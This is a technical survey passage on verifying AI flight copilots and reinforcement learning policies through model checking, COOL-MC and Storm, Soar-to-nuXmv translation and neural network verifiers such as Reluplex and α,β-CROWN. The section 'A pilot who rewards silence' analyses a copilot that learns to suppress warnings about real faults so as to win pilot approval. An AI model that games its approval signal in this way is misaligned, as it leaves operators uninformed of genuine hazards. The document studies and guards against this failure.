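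The researchers tried the exponential formula with high and low temperatures, and also simulated annealing, which starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it. A high temperature helps the copilot try both options early on, but makes it unreliable later. If warning had a score of 0.96 and silence −0.96, the copilot would stay silent 13 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but almost never at 0.1. Nason and Laird had the same problem in their tests on a puzzle, and attributed the mistakes that remained after training to random choices.

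Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the copilot learned the pilot's preferences, but their results don't fully support this. They report neither the number of trials nor the temperatures, so the paper doesn't show how long a real pilot would have to train the copilot. Some scores also contradict the stated preferences. Warning about small errors has a score of 0.95 for the inertial unit and −1.00 for lidar, but a table of the pilot's preferences lists a warning at the first level for lidar and none for the inertial unit. The scripted pilot's threshold of 9 would explain the lidar score but not the inertial unit's.

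The proofs in the same 2025 study can't answer this question, or even show that the scores stop changing, because the study's architecture model doesn't include the learning rule.

### A pilot who rewards silence

A busy pilot may reject correct warnings just to make them stop. Because the copilot's reward is the pilot's approval, it then learns not to warn about real faults and still scores well.

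A real pilot would also give less feedback than the scripted one, which scored silence as well as warnings. In the design that Ganeriwala and colleagues describe, the copilot receives a reward when the pilot accepts a warning and a penalty when the pilot rejects one, but no feedback when it stays silent. With Soar's default learning rate, a single rejection lowers the score for warning from 0 to −0.3, while the score for silence stays at 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the copilot would then warn about only one such fault in 21, so after a hasty rejection the pilot could have few chances to correct it by accepting later warnings.

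The fixed ranges limit the damage because the copilot must still warn about every error in the safety-critical range, however often the pilot rejects warnings. Soar could enforce this requirement. Nason and Laird explain that Soar uses learned scores only if the symbolic preferences, such as "reject this action", leave more than one best choice. A rule that rejects silence in the safety-critical range would therefore override any learned score. Ganeriwala and colleagues don't say whether they built the fixed ranges this way.

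Within the middle range, the pilot can still teach the copilot to stay silent, which can delay the first warning. Suppose, for illustration, that the middle range runs from 5 to 13 and a GPS error grows by 1 every 10 seconds. A copilot that has learned to stay silent throughout the range warns 80 seconds later than one that warns at the start. By then the aircraft may be much closer to a building, and the pilot has less time to decide.

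The team's main safety property offers little protection here. It allows an unreliable sensor to stay active if the pilot disagreed with the warning, so it holds even if the pilot rejects every warning. It also seems to depend on the copilot's own judgement of which sensors are unreliable, and the contract does not specify that judgement in the middle range. If the copilot has learned to treat a faulty GPS as reliable, the property holds vacuously.

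Designers could add a reward that doesn't come from the pilot. Soar adds up all the rewards for an action, so a replay after landing could deduct 2 points for silence about a fault that the flight data confirm. Even if the pilot had given 1 point for that silence, the total would be −1. The copilot would then sometimes warn against the pilot's wishes, and the designers would have to decide which faults a pilot may ignore. Lowering the safety-critical threshold has much the same effect and is easier to verify, because it replaces a learned choice with a fixed rule, but it also produces more warnings that the pilot doesn't want.

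## Model checking the trained policy

Once training ends, a policy is a fixed rule for choosing actions, whatever reward produced it. Engineers can combine the policy with a Markov decision process (MDP) that models its environment and calculate how likely the controller is to break a requirement. For a neural network, they do this by computing the network's action in every state it can reach. If a copilot is made of readable rules, a program can translate those rules into input for a model checker.

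### Building the induced Markov chain

The method needs an MDP, a policy and a property such as a PCTL formula. A program then builds the induced Markov chain one state at a time:

1. Start a list with the initial state.
2. Take a state from the list, give it to the policy and record the action it chooses.
3. Look up where that action can lead and with what probabilities, and add any new states to the list.
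4. Repeat until the list is empty, then solve the chain.

The program only asks for actions, so the policy can be a table, a list of rules or a large neural network.

Take an air taxi, with invented numbers. In *normal*, it stays normal at each step with probability 0.90, degrades with probability 0.05 and lands with probability 0.05. In *degraded*, the policy can divert to the nearest landing site or continue to the destination:

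| Action in *degraded* | Lands | Stays degraded | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Continue | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Let x be the probability of ever failing from *normal*, and y the same probability from *degraded*. If the policy diverts, the chain gives two equations:

y = 0.05 + 0.15y, so y = 0.05/0.85 = 0.059

x = 0.90x + 0.05y, so x = y/2 = 0.029

If the policy continues instead, y = 0.20/0.30 = 0.667 and x = 0.333. Only the diverting policy satisfies the requirement P≤0.05 [◇ *failed*].

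The diverting policy passes partly because half of all flights land without degrading. If the limit of 0.05 applied from the moment of degradation, as it should when a fault is rare, this policy would also exceed it, at 0.059.

The calculation also assumes that nobody overrides the policy. If the pilot may refuse the diversion at any step, the controller's choices are fixed but the pilot's are still open, so the model is still an MDP. The checker then searches for the pilot behaviour with the highest probability of failure, which is to refuse every time, and returns 0.333. When the pilot has final authority, verifying a limit of 0.05 therefore also requires an assumption about how often the pilot refuses.

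### COOL-MC and Storm

COOL-MC is a tool that carries out these steps for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers write the MDP in the language of the model checker PRISM, as a list of commands. Each command has a condition and a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In simplified form, the command for diverting is:

[divert] *degraded* → 0.80: *landed* + 0.15: *degraded* + 0.05: *failed*

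COOL-MC queries the policy, builds the chain and passes it to the model checker Storm, which solves the equations. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that Storm can either check whether a probability meets a given limit or compute the probability itself to a guaranteed precision.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, so ordering too many wastes donations, while ordering too few endangers patients. The policy sees the day of the week, the pending orders and the age of the stock. Training penalized a shortage five times as heavily as waste. How often the blood bank will run out can't be read from such a reward, but it can be computed from the induced chain. Within 200 steps, the probability of running out is 2.9 per cent, and the probability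 of filling the store, which can lead to waste, is 1.1 per cent.

The 200-step limit matters. If the risk of running out stayed constant, it would reach about 14 per cent over 1,000 steps.

Engineers can also change the policy's choices and repeat the check without retraining. When Gross replaced the medium-large orders with smaller ones, both probabilities hardly changed, which suggests that the policy places those orders when stock is already plentiful. For the air taxi, the same technique could show how much of the safety margin depends on a single decision, such as diverting.

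Small conventions in the tool can affect the result. If the network prefers an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. In *degraded*, that would be "continue", which raises the risk from 0.029 to 0.333. The result applies to the real aircraft only if its software makes the same substitution.

### Policies that randomise

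Many trained policies choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The learning copilot does this when it decides whether to warn. The chain then has to weight each action's outcomes by how often the policy chooses that action:

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a.

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Suppose the air taxi's policy diverts with probability 0.8 at each step in *degraded* and continues with probability 0.2. The probability of failing in that step is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, and the probability of staying degraded is 0.26. This gives y = 0.08/0.74 = 0.108 and x = 0.054, so the policy exceeds the limit. To meet it, the policy would have to divert with probability at least 0.83.

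An earlier version of COOL-MC kept only the likeliest action in each state. It would have treated this policy as one that always diverts and returned 0.029. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built the weighted chain instead and compared the two approaches on policies for simple games. They also let Storm analyse the MDP without any policy, which gives the highest probability that any policy could reach. Each entry below gives the probability, the number of states and the total time:

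| Game and event | Likeliest action only | Weighted chain | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road | 0.70 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.70 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.00 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: collision | 0.00 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.00 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.00 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.00 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

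In Crazy Climber, the policy never collides under the shortcut, but the real policy is certain to collide eventually. The property has no deadline, so a small chance of a bad move at each step can add up to certainty. In the other two games, the shortcut happened to give the right answer to two digits, but confirming this required building the weighted chain.

Almost all the time went into building the chains rather than solving them. The analysis without a policy was much faster because it did not query a network. But its result of 1.00 in every row is for the most extreme policy possible, which may be nothing like the trained one.

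The method of Gross and Spieker works for a network of any size, but it requires finite sets of states and actions. The policy must also be memoryless, meaning it chooses each action based only on the current state. Engineers can include a small memory by making it part of the state, as with the automaton that records whether the air taxi has answered an alert.

### Policies written by language models

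Model checking doesn't depend on how a policy was produced, so it can also check policies that weren't trained in the usual way. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write all the weights of small policy networks as plain numbers. The prompt contained the PRISM model, the property and the shape of the network.

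This is possible because a network can represent simple rules exactly. A common type of artificial neuron computes relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If e is a sensor error in whole numbers, then

relu(e − 8) − relu(e − 9)

is 1 when e is 9 or more and 0 when it is less. Two neurons are therefore enough to represent the preference of the scripted pilot who trained the copilot. A further neuron can combine several such conditions with "and".

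In all 18 runs on three tasks, the language model's first network achieved the highest probability any policy could reach. Six of the networks controlled a transporter with two jobs, and four of those six also completed three jobs with probability 1, although the language model had not seen that version of the task.

Gross also set a fuel-reserve requirement, and the pipeline found a policy that met it in all six runs. In one run, the language model first edited the network to agree better with a dataset of optimal actions. The share of matching actions rose to 98.4 per cent, but the edited policy broke the fuel requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the policy met the requirement again. A policy that chooses the right action in most states can still fail a requirement if the system often passes through the few states where it chooses wrongly.

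These policies were small, and the language models were given the same MDP that Storm used for the check. If the MDP misrepresents the aircraft, the mistake will affect both the policy and its verification.

### Translating the copilot's rules

The air taxi's first copilot consists of hand-written rules in Soar, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues could translate it directly. They already knew from the contracts that the team is safe if the copilot meets its guarantees. To show that the copilot's actual rules meet these guarantees, they wrote a program that turns Soar rules into a model for the checker nuXmv.

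One rule concerns take-off. If the current state is called "takeoff", the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9, the rule proposes an operator, Soar's word for an action, which is also called "takeoff". The translator first expands Soar's shorthand into full variable names. It then turns the rule's conditions into one line of a list that determines the operator's next value. With simplified names, the result is:

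| Condition | Next value of *operator* |
|---|---|
| *phase* = run ∧ *state* = takeoff ∧ *mode* = vertical ∧ *throttle* < 0.9 | takeoff |
| otherwise | unchanged |

The variable *phase* imitates Soar's cycle. In the "start" phase, the model tests the conditions of all rules to see whether one applies. In the "run" phase, it applies the selected rule.

nuXmv reads the list from the top and uses the first line whose condition is true. The translator puts rules that have a priority above those that have none. If two rules without priority both apply, the model therefore always follows the upper one, while Soar might follow the other. This is a serious limitation for a copilot that learns, because Soar uses its learned scores precisely when the rules leave more than one option.

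The researchers ran 24 queries on the scenario with the unreliable sensor and 26 on the aborted landing. Some queries checked that a quantity stays within bounds, such as the throttle never exceeding 1.0. Others checked for a required response, such as the copilot marking GPS as unreliable whenever its error exceeds the limit. The queries took between 6 and 67 execution steps for the sensor scenario and between 44 and 140 for the landing. The landing range is probably higher because the aircraft has to take off and fly before it can abort a landing.

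The model also needed a template of the aircraft's dynamics, taken from the flight simulator X-Plane, because the rules alone don't determine how the aircraft moves. The template links throttle to altitude, for instance, and sets the thresholds for sensor errors. Without it, the checker returned spurious counterexamples, such as full throttle at zero altitude and sensors that recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the errors.

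A spurious counterexample wastes some of an engineer's time, but a template that is too restrictive is more dangerous. If the template excludes behavior the real aircraft can produce, the checker will not search runs with that behavior and will miss any real failure among them.

### Nine errors

Between them, the contracts, the simulations and the model checker revealed nine errors:

| Kind of error | What was wrong |
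|---|---|
| Copilot design | The copilot had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because the interface software handled the answer |
| Copilot design | The throttle rules covered values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0 |
| Copilot design | The copilot missed the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
| Translation | The translator included an internal Soar marker that has no meaning in the model |
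| Copilot design | The copilot never reset the "abort landing" signal after dealing with it |
| Translation | The translator declared some variables as whole numbers although the rules used them as decimals |
| Copilot requirements | Misplaced parentheses changed which sensor the copilot had to recommend |
| Assumptions about the pilot | The model had the pilot select a landing option one step too late |
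| Copilot design | The copilot did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it |

Tests can easily miss a mistake like the gap at exactly 0.9, because most test values fall above or below it. A model checker covers the boundary along with all the other values.

The two translation errors are different because they were not faults in the copilot. The researchers noticed the wrongly declared variables when some properties passed suspiciously fast. Such a mistake can remove behaviour from the model. For example, if the throttle is declared as a whole number and a rule sets it to 0.5, no next state is possible, so the checker cannot continue the run and finds no counterexample. A simple precaution is to include a few properties that should fail, such as "the throttle never rises above 0.1". If one of them passes, something is wrong with the model.

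Translating by hand would not remove the risk. Ganeriwala and colleagues translated three small models of human thinking by hand in 2026 and called the work tedious and error-prone.

The proof about the rules also doesn't quite match the contract it was meant to support. The contract describes how the copilot switches to the sensor it has recommended, but the Soar program had no variable for a recommended sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore proved a similar property, that the copilot keeps its current sensor until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. This property doesn't cover which sensor the copilot switches to, which is where the last error in the table occurs. The researchers found the error while matching the contract to the nuXmv model. They recommend deriving the program from the contract and keeping the two aligned when either changes.

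### What the copilot learned

The 2021 translation left learning to future work, and later accounts disagree about how far the group got with it. Narayan, Ganeriwala and colleagues published *Assuring Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* in 2023. According to one passage in the 2025 copilot study by Ganeriwala and colleagues, the group's earlier framework, including the 2023 paper, had no preference learning, but another passage describes the 2025 study as extending it.

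According to Davis, who led the project at Collins Aerospace, the project proved each requirement for a version of the copilot with learning. This version had learned how early the pilot wants a warning, but showing that it had learned the right threshold would need a separate requirement.

Ganeriwala and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a 2025 framework automatically translates both Soar's rules and its reinforcement learning into nuXmv. But the 2025 copilot study supports its learned scores only with simulations, and the 2026 paper reports no automated verification. On this evidence, the group has proved that a learning copilot meets fixed requirements, but has not shown that it learns the right preferences.

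One way to verify such a copilot without modelling how it learns is to leave the learned choice open, as its contract does for intermediate errors. The proof must then also cover a copilot that never warns in that range, so it can fail for one that has learned sensibly.

The other way is to freeze the scores before the flight. The copilot then chooses at random with known probabilities, and the weighted chain gives its exact risk. Any later learning invalidates the result. Including the scores in the state would avoid this, but even with each of the 12 scores rounded to one of 21 values, the number of states would grow by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁵.

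### State explosion

Each variable added to a model multiplies the number of states by the number of values the variable can take. Engineers call this growth state explosion. Volk and colleagues illustrate it with a children's board game. A version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, while the full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has around 22,500.

Suppose a model of the air taxi has three sensor errors with 15 levels each, 100 × 100 × 50 position cells, and four states of pilot attention. The model then has 6.75 billion states. Gross and Spieker processed about 31 states per second in Crazy Climber, and at that rate, building the chain would take almost seven years. One more variable with ten values would increase that to almost seventy years.

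#### On-the-fly construction

COOL-MC keeps the model smaller by building only the states that the policy can reach from the initial state. The other states can't affect the result, so the guarantee is as strong as with the full model. In Avoidance, always taking the policy's most likely action reached only 625 of the 15,625 states.

The saving in states can disappear if the policy chooses actions at random. In all three games, the weighted chain had as many states as the full model. Randomised networks usually give every action a nonzero probability, so they can reach almost any state. Designers who want the smaller chain can deploy a version of the policy that always takes its most likely action. Checking the smaller chain is then exact, because it describes the deployed policy.

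#### Abstraction

An abstract model merges many similar states into one. Suppose *degraded* stands for thousands of situations, and diverting fails in one step with probability 0.03 in the mildest and 0.08 in the worst. If the aircraft stays degraded with probability 0.15 in all of them, the risk from *normal* lies between 0.018 and 0.047. The upper bound is below 0.05, so the requirement holds in all these situations.

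The upper bound can prove that the policy is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the worst situation had a failure probability of 0.10, the upper bound would be 0.059, which is too high to prove safety. The policy could still be safe, because the aircraft may seldom meet that situation. The engineer would have to split *degraded* into smaller groups and check again.

The policy may also choose different actions for situations in the same group. If it diverts in most of the merged situations and continues in a few, a cautious abstraction has to allow both actions in all of them. With the original numbers, the upper bound then rises to 0.333.

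Abstraction can also handle continuous quantities, such as speed, whose individual states can't all be listed. Gross and Spieker describe a method by Bacci and Parker that builds abstract models with interval probabilities for neural policies and refines them where the bounds are too loose. The method requires a solver to determine what the network does across a whole region of states. According to Gross and Spieker, such methods don't scale well to networks with many layers and neurons.

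#### Distillation

Engineers can also train a smaller model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network, and then check the tree. They can translate the tree line by line, like the Soar rules. However, a proof about the tree covers the network only if both choose the same action in every reachable state.

A copy of the trained policy can agree with it on most steps and still have a very different risk of failure. Under the diverting policy, the air taxi spends an average of 10 steps in *normal* and 0.59 in *degraded*. A copy that behaves identically in *normal* but continues in *degraded* would match the original on 94 per cent of recorded steps, but its risk of failure would be 33.3 per cent instead of 2.9 per cent.

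The safest solution is to deploy the tree and discard the network. The proof then applies to the software that is flying, though the tree may perform worse than the network.

#### Statistical model checking

When the chain is too large to build, a program can simulate it many times and count the failures. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to make

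n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, this is about 6,600. If 2.9 per cent of those runs failed, an engineer could say with 99 per cent confidence that the true figure is below 4.9 per cent, just inside the limit. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs.

This guarantee is statistical, so there is a small, known chance that it is wrong. It also requires many simulations when the event is rare. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one flight in a billion would take about three billion simulated flights without a failure. Storm can calculate such a probability directly if the chain is small enough to build, though the answer is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model.

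Simulation also requires every choice to have a probability. If the model leaves the pilot free to accept or refuse a diversion, the program has to pick a rule for the pilot before it can simulate a flight. If it assumed that the pilot refuses one diversion in ten, it would estimate a risk of about 4 per cent and would not show that the risk is 33 per cent for a pilot who always refuses.

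## Verifying the neural network on its own

COOL-MC gives the network one state at a time, so it cannot cover every state when inputs such as speed or distance are continuous. Neural network verifiers check a whole range of inputs at once. They need only the network and a requirement on its outputs, with no model of the aircraft or the pilot. However, their results apply only to a single decision.

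### The one-step question

The question has three parts: a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The network is safe on X if no input in X produces an output in Y:

¬∃x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y

Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that navigates by lidar. From the lidar readings and information about the goal, its network computes three scores: y₀ for driving forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, it must not choose forward, even if the readings are slightly wrong. If the correct inputs are c₁, c₂ and so on, and noise changes each by at most ε, then

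X = {x : |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i}

Y = {(y₀, y₁, y₂) : y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂)}

Suppose the forward distance is 0.40 and ε is 0.05. X then contains every forward reading from 0.35 to 0.45, combined with every allowed error in the other inputs. A proof covers all these combinations, but not an obstacle further to the left, which needs its own X.

In shared operation, the person's command may be one of the network's inputs. If the input set X includes the full range of steering force a driver can apply, the proof covers the network's decision for every driver, without a model of how drivers behave.

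### Exact solving

Take an invented network with one input and two ReLU neurons, which turn negative values into 0:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1

Outputs above 0.75 are unsafe. The network's output rises with x to 0.5 and then stays there, so the network is safe. A verifier has to prove this from the network's formula.

An SMT solver looks for an input that violates the requirement. Each neuron is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, with an output of 0. Once the solver has fixed these states, the network is linear and easy to check:

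| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | Output | Above 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 0.5 | x | no |
| active | active | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | no |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 | no |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

A verifier can check a ReLU network by splitting the problem into cases, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons. If no case contains a violation, the network is safe. But each extra neuron doubles the number of cases, and a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

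*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids splitting most neurons into separate active and inactive cases. Its solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, by letting a neuron's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input. The solver repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others.

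Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It gives each neuron a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output r must satisfy

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a to 1 forces r = z, and setting it to 0 forces r = 0. The solver then looks for the largest possible y. For the small network it finds 0.5, which is below the limit. Tight bounds l and u let the solver skip many combinations, so tools usually calculate them first.

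### Bounding the output

Bound propagation calculates a range for each layer from the previous layer's ranges. In the small network, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives −0.5 to 1 for y.

This range is an over-approximation. It contains every real output, but also impossible ones. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0.5 in the second. If R is the calculated set of outputs, there are three possible verdicts:

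- If R and Y have no output in common, the network is safe on X.
- If R lies entirely inside Y, the network violates the requirement, because every input in X gives an unsafe output.
- If R lies partly inside Y, the result is undecided, because the unsafe part of R may contain only impossible outputs.

The range from −0.5 to 1 includes values above and below 0.75, so plain intervals leave the question undecided. The result is also undecided for a network that fails on only a small part of X. Many tools therefore search separately for a counterexample, for instance by changing an input step by step in the direction that makes the output worse.

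Better bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on x. The first neuron's output is exactly x, because x is never negative. The second can be active or inactive, so the tool encloses it between two straight lines. For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line α(x − 0.5) never lies above ReLU(x − 0.5), so

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5) ≤ 1 − 0.5α

The bound is 1 with α = 0, no better than before, but 0.5 with α = 1, which proves safety. The tool α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes automatically, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In a large network, a slope that works well for one part of X can work poorly for another, so the bounds often remain too loose.

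### Branch and bound

A tool that can't reach a verdict can split the problem and calculate new bounds for each part. Suppose it splits the small network's inputs at 0.5. Below 0.5, the second neuron is inactive, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, both neurons are active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5.

The second calculation works because the tool kept the linear expressions, so x cancelled out. Plain intervals would give 0 to 1 for the right half, which leaves the property undecided. For a piece of width w in that half, plain intervals give an upper bound of 0.5 + w. Two pieces of width 0.25 are enough to prove a limit of 0.75, but a limit of 0.51 would take 50 pieces. With five inputs, cutting each range into 50 pieces would produce over 300 million boxes.

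Tools can also split on a neuron, treating it as active in one branch and inactive in the other. *PREMAP* (2024) explains the advantage: in each branch the neuron becomes exactly linear, so its approximation error disappears. Halving every one of d inputs creates 2ᵈ boxes, which is manageable for a controller with five inputs but not for an image with thousands of pixels. Splitting on inputs therefore suits small control problems, and splitting on neurons suits images. (In the small network the two coincide, because the second neuron switches on at x = 0.5.)

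A tool that can keep branching until it has fixed every neuron's state is complete, meaning that with enough time it always determines whether the property holds. But the number of branches can grow exponentially, and in practice the tool often reaches its time limit before it finishes.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 neural networks that takes up less than 3 megabytes could replace the table.

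Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

Developers had tested an earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this left situations between those samples untested. Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex solver to prove that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving another requirement, about a distant and much slower aircraft, took almost 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four others.

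The counterexamples needed interpretation. One requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks with a reported verdict. The researchers later accepted this behaviour because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, which made the requirement too strict. Another counterexample was a real fault. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network should have repeated that advice or reported "clear of conflict", but for some input it did neither. Simulations had already shown the same disagreement with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

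Verification time also depended on how much the inputs could vary. For one input point, proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01 and about four hours when it could vary by 0.1.

### The 2026 competition

The same networks are now a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The test pairs the networks with the ten ACAS Xu requirements to make 186 questions. In July 2026, three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving that the requirement held in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took under three seconds on each of the 45 networks to prove the requirement that had once taken almost 110 hours. Some of the speedup comes from faster hardware, including graphics processors.

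The main part of the competition had 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN came first, answering 3,164 of them (94 per cent) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 sets of questions in the main part. A year later, the main part had grown to 11 teams and 24 sets.

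SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searches for counterexamples and calculates optimized linear bounds but never branches, that is, never splits the problem. It answered 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu questions, which gives an indication of how much branching contributes.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 138 million, but size was a poor guide to difficulty, as five of the tests show:

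| Network | Parameters | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN | Answered by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 110 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 15 |

PyRAT answered most of the questions about VGGNet-16, the largest network, but few about the tiny drone controller. Some of the VGGNet-16 questions let only one pixel change, which probably leaves most neurons' states fixed. The drone questions cover larger regions of the drone's possible states and combine its controller with a network that approximates its motion. A claim that a tool "handles 138 million parameters" therefore means little without the size of the input set X.

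The taxiing controller steers by camera, which makes X hard to define. An engineer can write down a range for an aircraft's position, but not the set of all realistic runway images. The test therefore uses a network from earlier research, in which an image generator supplies the controller's input. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof covers every image that the generator produces for the chosen ranges of these inputs. It doesn't cover real images that the generator can't produce, such as a runway in heavy rain if the generator's training images showed none.

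### Tools on reinforcement learning policies

Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on policies for ACAS and three other tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and bringing an aircraft back into formation. Each policy was a fully connected ReLU network that chose from a fixed list of actions, and the verifiers checked whether sensor noise could change its choice.

Many tools took similar times on ACAS Xu. On the other tasks, tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. This advantage matters for controllers because an engineer may need to check thousands of separate regions. The survey still recommends exact solvers for debugging, where a concrete counterexample is the most useful result.

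### Finding all unsafe inputs

A counterexample is only one input. It does not show whether the network fails at an isolated point or across a large region, which an engineer needs to know before deciding whether to retrain the network or restrict its use. Some tools therefore look for the whole set of unsafe inputs:

Γ = {x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y}

If the limit for the small network were 0.4 instead of 0.75, Γ would contain every x above 0.4. *PREMAP* describes how to find such a set using linear bounds. Over the whole range, y is at least 0.5x, so every x above 0.8 is certainly unsafe. Since y is at most x, no x up to 0.4 is unsafe. Splitting the range at 0.5 makes the bounds exact, and the tool then finds all of Γ.

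Two measures describe how good an approximate answer B is. Coverage is the share of the unsafe region that B includes, and error is the share of B that is actually safe:

coverage = Vol(Γ ∩ B) / Vol(Γ)

error = Vol(B \ Γ) / Vol(B)

In the example, the first answer, from 0.8 to 1, has 33 per cent coverage (0.2/0.6) and no error. An answer from 0.35 to 1 would have full coverage and about 8 per cent error (0.05/0.65).

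The survey gives these results for VCAS, a collision-avoidance task, and for the aircraft returning to its formation:

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Formation | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
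| Formation | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, giving up about a tenth of the coverage cut the time from almost two hours to seconds. PREMAP has no error because it includes an input only if its bounds prove it unsafe. The other two approximate methods rely on samples.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) describe RF-ProVe in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. It trains decision trees on sampled inputs and takes from them the boxes that appear to contain only unsafe inputs. If a box contains too few samples, the method draws n new ones and keeps the box only if all of them are unsafe. To be confident with probability 1 − δ that at least a fraction R of the box is unsafe, it needs

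n = ln δ / ln R

For 99.9 per cent confidence that 99.5 per cent of a box is unsafe, this is about 1,380 samples, however large the network is.

Whether 90 per cent coverage is enough depends on the purpose. To collect extra training data, engineers can start with the regions they have found. But a system that blocks the controller only in those regions would still let it act in the tenth of Γ that was missed. To block every unsafe input, engineers need an over-approximation of Γ, which also contains some safe inputs that the system would then block. Volume also doesn't measure how often the controller encounters a region. A region that fills a thousandth of X could include the approach that an air taxi flies every day.

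### Safe decisions and unsafe trajectories

Suppose the lidar robot keeps moving while it turns, and a verifier has proved that the robot never chooses forward when an obstacle is ahead. The robot could still steer left, then right, then left again. Each decision satisfies the requirement, but the turns cancel out and the robot drives almost straight into the obstacle. The proof covers each choice separately and places no limit on the sequence.

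A network can also obey a safety rule at every step and still brake too late. Suppose the rule is that a car must never accelerate when an obstacle is less than 20 metres away. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. Even if the network brakes fully from 20 metres onwards, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

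Errors can also build up over time. A slight drift may not change any single decision but can still carry the vehicle into a situation that the engineers did not include in X.

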